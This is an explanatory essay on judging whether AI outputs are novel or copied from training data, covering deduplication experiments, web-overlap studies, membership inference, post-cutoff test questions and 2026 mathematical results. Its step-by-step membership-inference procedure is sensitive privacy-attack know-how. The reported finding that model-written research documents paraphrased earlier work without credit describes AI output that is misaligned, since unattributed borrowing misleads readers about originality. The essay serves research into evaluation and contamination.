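Retraining a model without the similar examples keeps the test items, and therefore their difficulty, the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). Researchers had treated CLIP's ability to recognize objects in unusual styles, such as sketches, as generalization because the sketches differ from the photographs in ImageNet, an older training set. But CLIP learned from web images, and an open version's training set, LAION-400M, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet.

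Accuracy rose with similarity to the training data, as it did for protein structures. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match there and up to 69% of those with a near-exact copy.

To find out whether the close matches were responsible, Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted every web image that was more similar to a test image than that test image's closest match in ImageNet. They then retrained the model on the remaining images, which were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so the close matches could not explain most of its success.

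A cruder deletion had a much larger effect. The researchers started with 199 million images and removed between 50 and 150 million of those most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell much faster than when they removed the same number at random, while removing the 100 million least similar images didn't reduce it. The two results are consistent if CLIP's accuracy depends on many broadly related images but not on near-copies. The more careful deletion left most of the related images in place, so it is evidence against copying but not evidence that CLIP can recognize sketches without training on related pictures.

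The deletion experiments of Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues are the closest equivalent for text, but they tested whether a model could complete a passage rather than solve a problem. A similar experiment on a benchmark would have to remove the duplicates of every item at once, because training on duplicates of some items can raise scores on the others.

### Whether models only interpolate

Some researchers describe language models as approximate retrievers. As Spiesberger and colleagues summarize this view, some outputs are combinations of nearby training documents, weighted by similarity. People often express the idea by saying that models interpolate between training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them.

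The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is clear for a single measurement. If the training examples are between 2 and 10 centimetres long, a length of 7 is interpolation and a length of 12 is extrapolation. For several measurements, the usual geometric definition counts a new example as interpolation if it is a weighted average of training examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in 2021 that by this definition, learning in high dimensions always amounts to extrapolation.

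A weighted average of the training examples has to fall within their range on every measurement. With 1,000 training examples, a new example from the same source falls within the range of any one measurement 99.8% of the time. If the measurements are independent, it falls within all the ranges 98% of the time for 10 measurements, but only 0.005% for 5,000. Even an example within every range may not be a weighted average of the training examples.

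Whether a passage counts as interpolation or extrapolation also depends on how we describe it. Suppose we describe each Skill-Mix passage with a list of zeros and ones that records which skills it contains. An average of zeros and ones can equal 0 or 1 only if all the values are the same, so no combination of skills is an average of other combinations. Every new combination then counts as extrapolation, however easy it is. If we record only the number of skills, a new combination of four skills lies between passages with three and five, so it counts as interpolation.

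This argument shows that the geometric definition is a poor test of generalization, but it doesn't refute the view that models rely on nearby examples. In high dimensions, nearly every new input would count as extrapolation even for a program that only copies the answer of the nearest training example. More informative tests are whether a model does better than such a program and how quickly its accuracy falls as a relevant distance increases.

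Spiesberger and colleagues also discuss the objection that developers may not need models that generalize far, because they can add every common task to the training data. They accept this as a legitimate goal if developers are open about it, but doubt that it would be equivalent to generalization in practice. Boltz-2, a successor to one of the four protein systems that Škrinjar and colleagues tested, shows the difference. It trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries, so more of the test structures were close to something in its training data, but its accuracy on those that were still unfamiliar did not noticeably improve. Adding data this way helps with drugs that resemble known ones, but much less with a molecule that binds in a new way.

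## Judging novelty when the training data are closed

The developers of the strongest models of 2026 don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it, measure distances to it or retrain a model without part of it. Outsiders can instead search other text as a substitute, infer from a model's behaviour what it was trained on, or set problems whose answers did not exist when training ended.

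### Searching a snapshot of the web

When the training data are closed, researchers usually search a large copy of the public web instead. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* to find out how much chatbots copy when nobody is trying to make them copy. They gave 3,696 ordinary requests for stories, tutorials, film reviews and other writing to chatbots that are now old, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. They then searched for the chatbots' text in 10 terabytes of web text they had assembled, dating up to March 2022.

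Their main measure is the overlap rate, the share of an answer's characters that lie inside a run of at least 50 characters found in the snapshot. They discounted text that the model could have copied from the request. The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. It was at least three times as high for explanatory writing as for creative writing, and exceeded 27% for encyclopedia articles. Only about 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. One match was 1,170 characters from a Wikipedia article on black holes.

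Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so some of the matches were stock phrases. To see how many such matches ordinary writing contains, Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on Reddit posts and film reviews that people had written after the models' training ended. The median human text had no match in any of the three kinds of writing they compared, while the median for models was as high as 7.5%. The average for human film reviews was above 7%, mostly because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped with the snapshot by at least 80%, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copied from other sites.

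An incomplete corpus makes a model's output look more novel than it is, because copies of the missing text go undetected. Aerni and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because the snapshot lacked everything published after March 2022 and any private text the developers had used. The human baseline only partly corrects for this, because the model can copy from private training text, which Reddit users can rarely do.

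The bound isn't strict, however, because a snapshot can also contain pages that a developer left out of training, and a match with one of those pages is not a copy of training text. To check that the matches reflected memorization, Aerni and colleagues had the models write news articles about events before and after the models' training cut-off. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Some of the difference may be coincidental, though. The snapshot contains no reports of the later events, so only articles about the earlier events could happen to share names and official phrases with reports of the same events.

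A snapshot would cover even less of a 2026 model's training data, which may include large amounts of synthetic text that was never on the web. A newer snapshot would include many pages containing text written by chatbots, so a match may mean that the page's text came from the model. A long, distinctive match in a page older than the model is still good evidence of copying, but finding no match is weak evidence of novelty.

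### Guessing from the model's behaviour

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Most methods look at how well the model predicts the text, since training on a text makes it easier to predict. That requires token probabilities, which many closed models don't reveal. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed a method that needs only the model's written output:

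1. Give the model the first half of the text and ask it to continue as closely to the original as it can. Repeat this 50 times.
2. For each continuation, calculate the coverage, which is the share of the real second half that lies inside runs of at least *L* tokens shared with the continuation.
3. Keep the highest coverage of the 50.
4. Classify the text as training data if that number is above a threshold.

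Hallinan and colleagues use the highest value because a model is unlikely to reproduce a text closely by accident, so one close continuation matters more than 49 poor ones.

They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The table shows how much the result depends on which texts they compared. The first test compares Wikipedia articles written before 2017, which they assume were in the training data, with articles written after March 1, 2024. The second compares two versions of the same articles, one from 2016 and one from 2024 or later.

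| Model | Different articles | Two versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The high scores in the first test are misleading. Training data that end in 2023 can include many accounts of a 2010 event but none of a 2024 event, so the model's continuations will match older articles better, even if it never trained on them. Hallinan and colleagues' other strong result, an AUC of 0.91 for GPT-3.5 Instruct on passages from books, has the same problem. That test compares famous books with books published after 2023, and a model can learn about a famous book from the many pages that discuss and quote it.

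The second test may score the newer models too low. The training data for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o run to late 2023, so they may include near-copies of the 2024 article versions that should be unfamiliar. GPT-3.5 Instruct's data ended in 2021 and Llama 1 came out in early 2023, which could be why their scores hardly changed. Hallinan and colleagues interpret the newer models' low scores as a sign of better privacy protection, but the test's design could also explain them.

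### How well membership inference works on matched texts

Differences in date and topic misled many earlier studies too. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) notes that "blind" methods, which never query the model, can do far better than published methods on the same tests. A blind method might classify every text that mentions 2024 as new. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports the same flaw in most tests for models that handle images or other media as well as text.

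Wang and colleagues solve this problem by testing a copy of an open-data model saved partway through training. They compare texts the model had already seen with texts scheduled for later. Both sets come from the same source, so a method can separate them only by detecting the effect of training.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched training texts for OLMo 2 with outside texts of similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar date and quality. It also dropped any outside text if 20% or more of its 13-grams occurred in the training corpus. A classifier using only the words of each text, without the model, then scored 0.50, so the obvious differences were gone. The best of 18 membership inference methods had an average AUC of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two sets moved scores by up to 0.42.

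One of the two best methods, which was also among the simplest, divides the model's error on a text by the text's compressed size, so that repetitive text doesn't look memorized just because it is easy to predict. Its AUC averaged 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on midtraining data, which included curated school mathematics. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of text rather than the stage of training. This is mildly encouraging for contamination checks, since curated mathematics problems resemble test questions.

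An AUC of 0.68 is still too low to judge individual texts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test questions were in the training data, and the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the new questions, the method would flag about 16 of the 100 questions from the training data and 45 of the 900 new ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged questions would have been in the training data.

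The signal for a single text is weak because large models train on huge datasets and see most texts only a few times, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Some researchers therefore combine the signals from many texts to test whether a whole dataset was in training. Under the same assumptions, the average scores of 100 training texts and 100 matched outside texts would differ by more than four standard errors. But a small mismatch in date or topic between the two groups would also add up across many texts, and nobody can check the outside texts against a closed model's training data.

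Membership inference has the same limits as exact matching. Most methods depend on wording, so they can miss that a model trained on a paraphrase of a text. A verbatim completion doesn't prove membership either. Liu and colleagues retrained models after removing exact copies of passages from the training data, and the models still completed many of those passages.

### Questions the model could not have seen

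A tester can use questions that first appeared after training ended, such as those from the November 2025 mathematics tournament used in the *CHIMERA* experiment, instead of trying to reconstruct the training data.

If a question was published after a model's training cut-off, the training data cannot contain copies or rewordings of it, but may contain older questions with the same solution, which test writers sometimes adapt. A developer's stated cut-off may not cover post-training data, and a model with web access can look up a question published yesterday. A question that was new to one model may be in the training data of the next, so testers have to compare dates again for every model.

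Private questions can stay useful longer because the organizers never publish them. But outsiders then can't check how closely the questions resemble public ones, and testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers. A research dispute shows why this matters. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem, partly with OpenAI's programming tool Codex. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports their allegation that their unpublished work may have influenced the model's output. Alpöge works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and outsiders can't check the allegation because they don't have the training data.

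Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date and see whether it can work out something that people discovered later. The tester already knows the right answer and doesn't have to wait for new discoveries. The main risk is misdated text, since a single page of a modern preface in an old book could reveal the answer. The tester's wording can also hint at it. These models will tend to be weaker than current ones because there is less old text to learn from. Since the method requires training a new model, it can't show whether an existing closed model's answer is original.

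### Open problems that had already been solved

If a problem is really open, there should be no solution for a model to copy. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps track of them on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. GPT-5 had actually found published solutions, and Bloom's site listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

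Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how this began. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was using ChatGPT to check the literature on one problem, and it gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, who works for OpenAI, then used it to look for solutions to other problems. ChatGPT's references made the mistake easy to discover. If a model had written out one of those proofs from memory without a reference, the proof would have looked like a new result.

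Such solutions can be very hard to find. Google's Gemini traced one to a remark in a 1981 paper whose author had not realized that it settled an Erdős problem. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that for most of the Erdős problems AI had solved by then, someone later found a solution in the literature. Problem 728 was an exception, though researchers found similar results with similar proofs. Tao pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem and that mathematicians had only recently reconstructed what he meant, which helps explain why nobody had published a solution.

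An article quoted by Human Progress reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October, mostly through literature searches. It also reported that in at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human help.

A problem's open status is therefore stronger evidence of novelty when more experts have tried to solve it. Physics World describes an Erdős problem that had resisted mathematicians for 60 years before a language model solved it in 2026. Mathematicians had started by restating the problem in terms of probability. The model took a different route, and its proof was less than a page long. The unusual route is further evidence that the model didn't copy the proof, because people working on the problem would probably have noticed an existing solution that short.

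### The mathematical results of 2026

The evidence became much stronger on October 6, when OpenAI published an internal model's results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and described 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted.

The number of problems attempted matters for novelty as well as for the success rate. If 2% of the 4,000 problems had forgotten solutions, that would be 80 problems, about a third of the number fully solved. These could make up a large share of the successes of a model good at recalling or reconstructing old proofs. The most famous problems are unlikely to have forgotten solutions, but each of the more obscure ones needs its own literature search.

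It is hard to imagine an overlooked source for some of the results. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros lie on a single line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros lies beyond 7/8. Before this, mathematicians could exclude only a thin region that keeps narrowing farther along the line.

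Six weeks later, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers confirmed within a day that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept it.

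These checks establish that the proof is correct, but a proof copied from a book would also pass them. The evidence for novelty is that nobody had published a proof in 167 years, although this was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. However, Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of about 900 pages without AI and shared it privately months earlier. The draft became public only hours after Alpöge's announcement. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, readers using AI models soon reported problems in the draft, so even someone with access to it may not have had a complete proof to copy.

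The ideas in Alpöge's proof, however, draw on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites. The length of the code doesn't show how much is new either. The library builds directly only on Mathlib, a shared collection of mathematics already written in Lean, so it has to prove any established result it uses that Mathlib lacks.

The proof also came from months of joint work between Alpöge and Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so they are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's guidance.

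Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection would be a major discovery even if every part of the proof had an existing source. Mathematicians can't yet say how much of Alpöge's proof is new in either sense because it is long and nobody has written a readable account of it.

### Tracing borrowed ideas

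Only someone who knows a field well can recognize a borrowed idea in new wording. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models, rather than rate how novel the documents seemed. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the source papers' authors confirmed the matches. These documents didn't credit their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at detecting the overlap.

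The models are now old, so the 24% is weak evidence about current ones. Interpreting it also requires a human baseline, because researchers borrow from one another too. Asking experts to look for sources is still useful, because an expert who only rates novelty can mistake an unfamiliar idea for a new one. Experts who search can still miss a source, so their count of borrowed work is more likely to be too low than too high.

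The October proofs show that a proof can borrow techniques and still be original. The mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, along with two papers that rely on it. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He still called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Leech and colleagues describe the 7/8 result similarly. The result includes a new tool for studying prime numbers, but the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

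Sauer could identify the source because it was his own work. For other results, the model's reasoning might show which papers it relied on, but OpenAI published summaries of that reasoning for only ten problems. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to improve the citations in future releases. Better citations would help readers trace an idea when the model or its developers can identify its source, but a model may also use ideas from its training data that it cannot attribute.
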